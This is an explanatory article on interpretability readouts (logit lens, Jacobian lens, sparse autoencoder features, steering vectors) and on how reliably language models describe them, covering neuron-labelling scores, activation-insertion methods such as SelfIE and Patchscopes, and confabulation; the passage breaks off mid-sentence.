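# Asking a language model to explain its own internals: what the explanations show about an interpretability readout

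## What is a readout, and what does it mean to ask a model to explain one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. When researchers apply its tools to a large language model, they usually get ranked lists of words, the identification numbers of active components, or directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Someone then has to work out what these mean, and researchers increasingly give that job to a language model. They show it the result, or feed the raw numbers into it, and ask for a description in plain English. "Reprompting" is a convenient word for this practice, though not an established term.

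A language model can write a plausible explanation of almost any list of words, even a list that carries no information. The value of such an explanation depends on what the tool measured and what the describing model was shown.

### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it maintains a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, which each layer takes as input and adds to. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the current token's identity. Attention blocks then bring in information from earlier positions, and other blocks process what is already there. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into a score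 for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. A readout is whatever an interpretability tool returns about an activation. The target model is the model whose activations the tool examines.

### Four kinds of readout

The logit lens is the simplest tool. It applies the unembedding to a middle layer as though that layer were the last:

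$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and norm is the rescaling the model ordinarily performs before its output. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers look at the top few entries. This takes almost no compute, but it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final one. The assumption is reasonable near the output and less so in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

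The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their starting point is a small nudge to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers carry the nudge forward, so that it shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough nudge the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers average this matrix over source positions, over later positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

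$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and then apply the usual unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Fitting the J-lens takes more computation, since each prompt requires one backward pass for every dimension of the activation, but this is done only once per model.

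A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to produce a word and the way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general tendency. A J-lens list is therefore meant to show which words an activation like this one makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. A listed word may never appear in the output, and the list does not establish that the model used the concept on this prompt.

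Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the list as an expectation over the model's future outputs. They measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average and found that some of the strong effects fall on the same token or the next few, while others run through a small number of influential positions. On this account, a J-lens list mixes words that are about to appear with concepts that matter for longer, and the ranking doesn't show which are which. Their analysis also suggests that the lens performs poorly in early layers because the error of a linear approximation grows with the number of layers it replaces. Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

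A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and the readout is the set of features active on a given token, with their strengths. Because features aren't tied to the model's vocabulary, they can capture things that no single word names, such as a grammatical pattern. They have no labels at first, so a person or a model has to name each one by looking through the passages that activate it most strongly.

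A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to the residual stream in order to change the model's behaviour:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues build such a vector for a concept by recording the activation just before the model answers the request "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. Even though someone built the vector on purpose, it still needs interpreting, because its label records only what the researcher intended. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial article on the Hugging Face site, points out that a direction obtained by contrasting examples may also contain whatever else differed between them.

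### Why researchers want a description in words

Readouts are terse, and there are many of them. Gurnee and colleagues typically report on 25 layers of a model, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens would yield 25,000 ranked lists. Many of the lists are also ambiguous. The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so the concept of a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) shows up as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. At some positions the researchers could make no sense of the top words.

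A description in sentences could resolve some of this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) names two advantages of one method that produces such descriptions: people can read them without first studying top-activating examples, and they can include concepts the researcher did not think to look for. The second advantage matters particularly for safety work, because a conventional probe (a small classifier trained on activations) tests only for a property that someone chose in advance.

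### A worked example

*J-Space* applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spider" does not occur in the prompt. The logit lens gives tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers shown. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, its list shifts towards anatomical words such as "legs" and "claws".

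Suppose a researcher gives the list from layer 23 to a verbaliser, the model that writes the plain-language description, and it answers, "The model is recalling a spider in order to count its legs." The list supports the mention of a spider, but the verbaliser added the purpose ("in order to") and the next step ("count its legs"). The Gemma prompt does not ask for a number of legs, and the sentence could just as well continue with eyes or silk glands.

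The additions might still be true. The lists from higher layers, with "legs" and then "eight", lend them some support. Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that does ask for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They swapped the activation's component along the "spider" direction for its component along the "ant" direction and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer went from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts like this one, a similar swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. So a claim about a next step can be correct, and researchers can check it. But the swap justifies the claim only for that model and that prompt, and a verbaliser given a word list from Gemma has no such evidence.

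A model asked to explain a readout has a prior, which is what it would say from the prompt and its own knowledge if the readout carried no signal. Spiders and eight legs appear together so often in text that a model could produce a sentence about both from the word "spiders" alone. A description is faithful if it is true of what the activation encodes. A confabulation is a fluent claim that neither the activation nor the context supports. One sentence can contain both. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about trained verbalisers, whose explanations may mix useful information with unsupported claims.

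Even a faithful description of a readout shares the readout's limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that lenses, probes and verbalisers mainly reveal what can be decoded from an activation. Later layers may not use that information. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a page on the reference site Oliver's Notes, similarly warns against treating a sequence of lens readouts as a timeline of thought, or a word's high score as proof that the model acts on that word. The phrase "is recalling a spider in order to" makes both mistakes, and language models easily write phrases like it.

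### Three routes to an explanation

Researchers have three main ways of obtaining a description, and they differ in what the describing model receives.

A researcher can supply the readout as text by pasting the word list, or a feature's top-activating passages, into an ordinary prompt with a request for a description (the interpretation prompt). Any capable language model can serve as the verbaliser. It never receives the activation, so it has no access to whatever the lens dropped, and errors in the list carry over into the description. The answer is evidence about the target model only so far as the list is, and the rest is the verbaliser's inference. Researchers may include the original input text to help with ambiguous words, but the verbaliser could then describe a spider from the sentence about webs without using the list.

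Alternatively, the researcher can run the verbaliser on an interpretation prompt and insert the activation itself into the verbaliser's residual stream at a chosen layer. The remaining layers then process the vector along with the words of the prompt. Because different models do not share coordinates, the verbaliser is often a copy of the target model, or else a model trained to accept the target's vectors. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts the directions of sparse autoencoder features in this way. Its prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At the time of use, the verbaliser receives only this prompt and the inserted direction, so anything specific in its answer must come from the direction or from the verbaliser's prior.

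This gives the verbaliser more material than a list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that free-text methods can express relationships and longer concepts that the J-lens cannot, though they require more resources and are more likely to confabulate. But the extra material doesn't make the source of an answer clearer, because an activation also carries traces of the text that the target model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection that a model trained for this task can answer by rewriting the nearby text. A correct description of a spider might then show only that the activation followed a sentence about webs. Researchers want privileged information, which the target model's internals reveal but its input text and ordinary outputs do not.

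The remaining option is to ask the target model directly. This is not strictly reprompting, because the model is not given a readout, but it aims at the same kind of answer. Through attention, the model's later positions can draw on activations from earlier ones, so the model may have some access to its own processing. Gurnee and colleagues report some evidence that models can name what the J-lens lists. However, the model could also guess the answer from the text of the conversation.

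To separate access from guessing, the researchers inject a concept that the model can't infer from the text. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, that this happens on half of the trials, and that it should report any injected thought and say what it is about. The researchers then add a direction for some word, such as "lightning", to the activations while the model processes the question. The word appears nowhere in the conversation, so a model that names it more often than chance must have used the altered activations. With the spider prompt, by contrast, a model asked what it was thinking of could get the right answer by solving the riddle a second time.

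## What happens when a model is given the readout as text?

Most of the evidence on how well a verbaliser can explain a readout from text alone comes from automated labelling, in which one language model names the components of another. A component responds to thousands of passages, so researchers can check the predictions its label implies. Lens word lists are harder to check because each one describes a single activation on a single prompt.

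### Labels from the text that activates a neuron

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron is a single unit in the blocks that alternate with a transformer's attention blocks. It outputs one number at every token and fires when that number is above zero.

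The procedure has three steps. The researchers collect passages on which the neuron fires strongly and show them to GPT-4, with the neuron's value at each token. GPT-4, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the explainer in this role, returns a short label such as "days of the week". A second copy then receives the label without the neuron's values and predicts the value at every token of a set of passages. Finally, the researchers compute the correlation between the actual values $a_i$ and the predicted values $\hat a_i$:

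$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 is what guessing would produce. Researchers call this method simulation scoring. It works better than judging a label by reading it, because a fluent label that doesn't help predict the activation gets a low score.

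OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were uninteresting. GPT-4's labels were also worse than the ones people wrote. Scores improved when the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then had it revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

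Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring labels, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words that it covers, put the words in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered it. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the text that its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the text that made the neuron fire. For instance, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

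The combined accuracy measure (F1) for these labels was 0.56, against zero when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random. But within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was about −0.1, although every simulation score in the sample was at least 0.8, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

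The weakness comes from how few passages go into the score: five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The error shows only if one of the five random passages contains "2001", and if a fraction $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of that is

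$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, the scorer will miss the error 99.95% of the time. An overly broad label therefore barely lowers the explainer's score, and Bills and colleagues had noticed that their own labels tended to be too broad.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. If a neuron represents years, then setting it to the value it has for the year 2000 while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should produce the answer 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of neurons that shared a label. Neurons chosen by their labels affected the answers about as much as randomly chosen neurons did, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their values tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. This is partly due to using neurons as the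 unit, since a model can spread one concept over hundreds of them. It still means that a label with a high score can be useless for deciding which part of a model to edit.

Some of the labels were also too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear, to both a reader and a scoring model, whether pasta counts.

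### What later scores changed

Later researchers mostly label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and they use scores that take less compute. In detection, a model gets the label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages come with certain words marked, and the model checks whether the marked words fit the label. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature for the "tight end" position in American football, where marks around "tight end" are correct and marks around an ordinary word such as "about" are not. Purity instead measures whether the feature's strongest activations belong exclusively to the labelled concept.

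These scores also use larger and more varied samples. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests each label on 50 activating and 50 random passages and, for detection and fuzzing, draws the activating ones from ten bands of activation strength. A label that describes only a feature's strongest activations is therefore less likely to score well. This does little about the "2001" problem, because a random passage is still unlikely to contain the rare word that would show a label is too broad.

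The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features under different conditions on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Rewording a label barely changed its simulation score, but drawing a new sample of activating passages from the same corpus changed it so much that agreement between samples was no better than chance. Detection was the most stable of the four scores, though it still depended heavily on the corpus and the sample of passages. Fuzzing was unreliable under every condition, including rewording.

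Averages hide most of this. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. An average over hundreds of labels can therefore be informative even when individual scores are not, so a researcher who wants to rely on a particular label should first rescore it on new passages.

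### Labels from the words a feature promotes

A label built from activating passages describes what activates a feature but not what the feature does next. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops and might be either preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) described features by their effect on the model's output. Their first method, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to a feature's direction instead of an activation. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases the verbaliser receives a word list and no passages, as it would with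 a lens readout.

The researchers compared these labels with the usual kind in two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text and did the same with two random features. They then asked a judge model which of the three texts matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

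Each kind of label did better on the test that matched its evidence, often by up to 15–30%. Labels that drew on all the evidence did best overall. On Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6–10% in both tests. Labels from word lists were sometimes nearly as good as labels from passages, even on the input test. For one group of Gemma features, labels from the two word lists together came within 3.5 points of labels from passages and took a small fraction of the computation.

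The text that activates a feature can differ a good deal from the words the feature promotes. One feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared passage-based and VocabProj (word-list) descriptions by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the VocabProj description was more general, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. So a verbaliser given only the passages or only the word list can write an accurate label and still miss part of what the feature does. However, both tests are fairly lenient, and the researchers describe the output test as noisy.

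### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

If a good score meant that researchers had found something the model learned, features from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

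The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped on the largest model and differed more clearly on the smallest models. Fuzzing is the least reliable of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues examined, but this comparison uses averages, and detection gave similar results.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of every token a new random embedding. Scores fell to around chance, so the labelling procedure does respond to something real, which in the randomised models is mostly the identity of words. A random network still gives the word "river" a similar vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it and a verbaliser can correctly write "the word river". Features from the randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained models, features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits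 the idea that they become more abstract.

The experiment shows that a high average score can't establish that a feature reflects anything the model learned. It doesn't show that labels for trained models are wrong, and even the labels for the random models may well be accurate. A label that names a single word is especially suspect, because the input text alone is enough to produce it. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same pipeline on a randomised model and measure how abstract the features are.

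### Word lists from a lens

With a lens readout, the verbaliser usually gets the top few words for one activation and has to describe what they have in common. Researchers have no further passages on which to score its answer, and the word list depends partly on how they built the lens.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by averaging one J-lens over 100 English texts and another over 100 Chinese texts, then applying both to the same activations from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top words on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top words on only 1–10%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51–80% of prompts.

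In one prompt, the Qwen model is asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English lens returns "London" and the Chinese lens returns 伦敦, the Chinese word for London. A verbaliser given the English list might report that the model reads Chinese and thinks in English, but it would have no reason to say this if given the Chinese list. Gurnee and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from English words in their own lists, but the language of the words does not by itself support it.

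The topic holds up better than the language. He and colleagues broke each word's score into parts that different words can share. A lens scores a token $v$ by multiplying its transformed activation $\tilde h$ by that token's row $w_v$ of the unembedding matrix. The researchers approximated each row with a small number of shared directions $d_i$:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $z_{v,i}$ is the weight of direction $i$ in the row, and $r_v$ is the part the approximation misses. Direction $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,\tilde h^\top d_i$ to the word's score. For "London" and 伦敦, the same direction contributes most. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words, the largest contributor was still the same 44% of the time on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. "Something about London" is therefore a safer reading than "the word London, in English",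 though in many cases the largest contributor changed too.

The same method shows how much a word list leaves out. The word "bug" has a single row in the unembedding matrix, so it looks the same in a list whether the text is about insects or software. He and colleagues used these contributions to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. With eight directions per sense, they identified the right sense about 90% of the time on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A verbaliser given only "bug" has to infer the sense from the neighbouring words or the original text, although the vector behind the list contained that information.

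A lens can also return words that carry no information about the prompt. In an independent replication on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token on all 11 layers tested in the small version and on 22 of 23 in the medium one. When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of entries in the lens matrix, the J-lens appeared to do better than the logit lens on 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a fair guess at what comes next, so the J-lens could score well even though its output was largely unrelated to the prompt.

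This was an informal project on two small models. It used far fewer texts for fitting than Gurnee and colleagues did, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results provide little evidence about the J-lens on large models. They are relevant to reprompting because a lens can do well on a summary measure even when its lists contain little more than punctuation marks and common words, and a verbaliser asked for the theme of such a list may still supply one. Anyone who passes lists to a verbaliser should first check how often the same words turn up on unrelated prompts.

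Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the workspace paper publicly, and the review is favourable but similarly cautious. The reviewer, whose group had reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, found the evidence for intermediate concepts persuasive, especially the swaps that change an answer. But the reviewer expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to return some false positives, and considers it clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them. The reviewer also questions the claim about thinking in English, because if English tokens have larger rows in the unembedding matrix, that alone will push them towards the top of a ranked list.

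In one of Anthropic's case studies, the J-lens lists revealed that Claude had recognised a prompt injection. The reviewer suspected that reprompting would reveal this too, and that pasting the top ten words from every position and layer into a language model's prompt would be enough. This is a modest and sensible job for a verbaliser, because it only has to flag a possibility in a large set of lists, and someone can then test that possibility by other means.

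### A reading tested by steering

Members of the same group later tested readings of this kind. On Qwen 3.6 27B, their J-lens returned Chinese tokens such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean") when the model read puns, lines of poetry and other text whose genre was unclear. When the researchers put "A poem:" before the text, these tokens largely disappeared. The researchers called them "meta-tokens" and interpreted them as a sign that the model was working out what kind of text it was reading.

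That reading is plausible, but so are several others. The tokens might only accompany the process, or reflect phrases that often follow such sentences in Chinese. To test the reading, the researchers subtracted the tokens' directions from the residual stream and measured how often the model still recognised the pun or the poem. They did the same with random directions, and separately found the largest strength for each direction at which the model still wrote coherently. They needed these controls because almost any large enough change to the residual stream will damage a model's answers.

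Removing the meta-token directions consistently reduced recognition, while removing random directions had little or no effect. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. The results with random directions rule out general damage as the explanation, but the steering may have suppressed talk about meanings more broadly. Another limitation is that a language model judged the answers. A gentler intervention, which removed only the activation's existing component along the direction, generally had no effect. The researchers attribute this to an imperfect match between the lens direction and the one the model uses.

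In another case, the word was informative although its direction wasn't. The token "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appeared when the model had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, which can be done by multiplying them and dividing by their greatest common divisor. Steering with the lens direction for "gcd" did not support the idea that the model was using this method. So the researchers built new directions for particular values of the divisor by averaging activations over problems that shared it. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the correct answer is 270. When they replaced the value 9 with 3, the model could be made to answer 810, which is the product of 27 and 90 divided by 3.

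In this case, the word list suggested a hypothesis, which a separate experiment then supported. Such successes may be uncommon, because an automated search for more meta-tokens found few that could not be predicted from the surrounding text.

### A scrambled list

Steering takes some effort and access to the target model, but an easier check needs only the verbaliser. In an invented example, a researcher applies a lens while a model reads a request to chase a late payment, and gets the list "overdue, invoice, polite, remind, payment, sorry". The verbaliser writes, "The model is planning a courteous reminder about an unpaid bill."

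The researcher then makes a scrambled list by taking one word from each of six unrelated prompts, at the same layer and rank: "harvest, clause, polite, seventeen, mirror, debt". (Shuffling the original six words would leave their theme intact.) Given the same interpretation prompt, the verbaliser writes, "The model is considering a formal agreement about a farm debt and how each side sees the other." This explanation is just as confident, even though no activation encoded the thought it describes.

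The first description could still be correct, and in this case a reader can see that the words support it. But the verbaliser's confidence is no longer a reason to believe it. Suppose the researcher repeats the test with 100 lists of each kind, and the verbaliser names a definite theme for 95 real lists and 90 scrambled ones. The ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{theme}\mid\text{real list})}{P(\text{theme}\mid\text{scrambled list})}=\frac{0.95}{0.90}\approx 1.06$$

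If someone thinks a list is equally likely to be real or scrambled, learning that the verbaliser found a theme should raise their estimate that the list is real from 50% to about 51%. If the verbaliser had found a theme in only 10 of the scrambled lists, the ratio would be 9.5 and the estimate would rise to about 90%. An interpretation prompt that explicitly allows the answer "no common theme" may reduce the number of scrambled lists in which the verbaliser finds a theme.

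If the researcher includes the payment request in both prompts, both descriptions will probably mention an unpaid bill, so the useful comparison is between what each description adds to the request.

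## What happens when the activation itself is put into the prompt?

A word list drops much of what an activation encodes, so researchers sometimes insert the activation itself into the verbaliser's prompt. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (*SelfIE*) and Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (*Patchscopes*) developed this idea independently in early 2024. Both groups used existing language models without further training. Later groups trained models specifically to read activations.

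### One run, step by step

To interpret an activation from the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the target model on the prompt and save the activation $h_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$.
2. Write an interpretation prompt with a placeholder, such as "X", where the thing to describe would normally stand. Chen and colleagues put the placeholder in the user's message and began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".
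3. Run the verbaliser on this prompt and, at a chosen layer $k$, overwrite the vector at the placeholder's position $s$:

$$\bar h_s^{k} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$$

4. Let the remaining layers run, and generate text as usual. Later positions attend to the placeholder as they would to any word, so the model continues as if the activation were the message it has to summarise.

Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as both the target model and the verbaliser. They repeated the placeholder five times and overwrote all five copies with the activation at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. Layer 3 may not be able to use a vector from layer 40, but the researchers hypothesise that the layers share a format to some extent because they all add to the same residual stream.

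Ghandeharioun and colleagues described a more general version, in which the verbaliser can be a different model and a function can transform the activation before insertion. The logit lens is a special case in which the researcher inserts the unchanged activation at the last layer and reads off the scores for the next token. Inserting it at an earlier layer gives the model more layers to process it.

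Their best-known example follows the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the early layers of Vicuna 13B. The interpretation prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, where the researchers inserted the phrase's last-token activation. When the activation came from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and from layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. From layer 6, it named Diana, gave the years of her birth and death and mentioned her humanitarian work.

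The sequence suggests that the model combines the words of the name over several layers, but it doesn't show that the activation at layer 6 encodes Diana's dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. The activation only has to identify Diana, and the verbaliser can supply the rest from memory.

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two apart. Their example is the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the activation might encode only the mountain. For each word $t_j$ of the description, they compare its probability with and without the inserted activation $h$, given the interpretation prompt $I$ and the words already written:

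$$\text{relevancy}(t_j) = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

The score picks out words that depend on the activation. Once the model has written "Mount Everest", "tourist attraction" is fairly likely regardless of the activation, so it should score low. But a high-scoring word can still be wrong, because an activation that the verbaliser misreads can also raise the probability of a wrong word.

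### What untrained models can read

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on factual questions. They took the activation for a subject such as "United States" from ordinary sentences and inserted it in place of the x in prompts such as "The largest city in x". On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the method beat a conventional trained probe on six of twelve tasks and did significantly worse on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, the method's accuracy was 48%, against 5% for the probe.

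The comparison favours the insertion method in two respects. The researchers counted the insertion method as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while the probe had one guess. Six of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe. Separately, the prompt lets the model retrieve the answer after the insertion. If the activation encodes "Microsoft", the later layers can retrieve the chief executive's name from the model's weights. So the result shows that the activation identifies the company, but not that it already encoded the executive.

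Chen and colleagues used a task that could be answered only from the text, not from general knowledge. The passages, made with the text-based game generator TextWorld, described actions that left an object in one of two states. The researchers inserted the activation from the object's last mention into the prompt and asked the model to choose between the states. Accuracy was roughly 60–80%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

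### Choices that change the answer

The researcher has to choose a source layer, an insertion layer, a strength for the inserted vector and the wording of the prompt. Each choice can change the description while the activation stays the same.

The information available in an activation depends on the layer it comes from. In the Diana example, a researcher who looked only at layer 2 would conclude that the activation represented Wales. In the comparison with probes, the insertion method did worse mostly on activations from late layers, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute to a shift towards predicting the next token.

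The insertion layer matters because the placeholder has its own meaning. If the researcher overwrites "x" only at layer 10, the first ten layers have already processed it as the letter x, and later positions can still attend to those earlier vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this contaminated some of their descriptions. The quality of those descriptions rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined.

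The wording of the prompt can determine whether the method appears to work. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged the activations of a scientific document and inserted the result into Qwen3-4B. When the prompt asked for the document's specific topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt was the opening "The following is a scientific abstract.", the continuation contained information about the topic. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt would probably have concluded that the activation contained no information about the document. Even with the second prompt, the signal was weak, and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

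The strength of the inserted vector is hardest to set when the vector isn't an activation. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction with no natural length, so the researcher has to choose a length for it.

### The same trick on sparse autoencoder features

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B, "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and replaced X with a feature's direction at layer 2. When the direction was too short, the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, and when it was too long, the explanations became generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The model usually gave its best explanation at a length in between, which varied with the feature.

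Trying every length and keeping the most sensible explanation would let the researcher's expectations decide the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that doesn't depend on reading the answer. One candidate was self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the activation at the end of the prompt, which indicates whether the model has picked the feature up. It keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. Another was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which is low when the model is certain and which grows at large lengths. They combined the two after rescaling them:

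$$\text{composite} = \alpha\cdot\text{self-similarity} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}$$

The three explanations with the highest composite score agreed with existing labels for about 54% of features, according to a judge model. The researchers read 100 of the disagreements. Under a lenient standard, only the model's explanation was correct in 33 cases, and only the existing label was correct in 9. Under a stricter standard, these numbers were 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few passages per feature. The result is still useful, since a 2-billion-parameter model produced comparable labels without any passages.

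The stricter standard made such a difference because the prompt is designed to elicit a word's meaning, and some features don't represent a meaning. One feature fires on words that begin with "Char". When prompted for its meaning, Gemma produced "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and, on another attempt, "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". Each answer sensibly defines a word that activates the feature, but neither would lead a reader to the shared opening letters. Prompting the model to repeat X four times recovered those letters to some extent. Kharlapenko and colleagues recommend treating low self-similarity as a warning of a failed explanation, but this misses some failures. The model wrongly explained their feature for "Sara" and "trace" with both prompts, even though the feature had high self-similarity.

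### Where the training answers come from

An untrained verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so its failures may come more from unfamiliar input than from missing information. One remedy is to train it on activations paired with correct descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of such training significantly improves on untrained methods for describing a model's features. But nobody can read the correct description off an activation, so researchers have to get the descriptions from another source.

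Pan, Chen and Steinhardt took them from prompts in LatentQA, which they introduced in 2024. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, a commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as a persona, together with a question and answer about it. The target model reads the control prompt, and the researchers record its activations. They then train the verbaliser to produce the answer $a$ from the question $q$ and the activations $h$:

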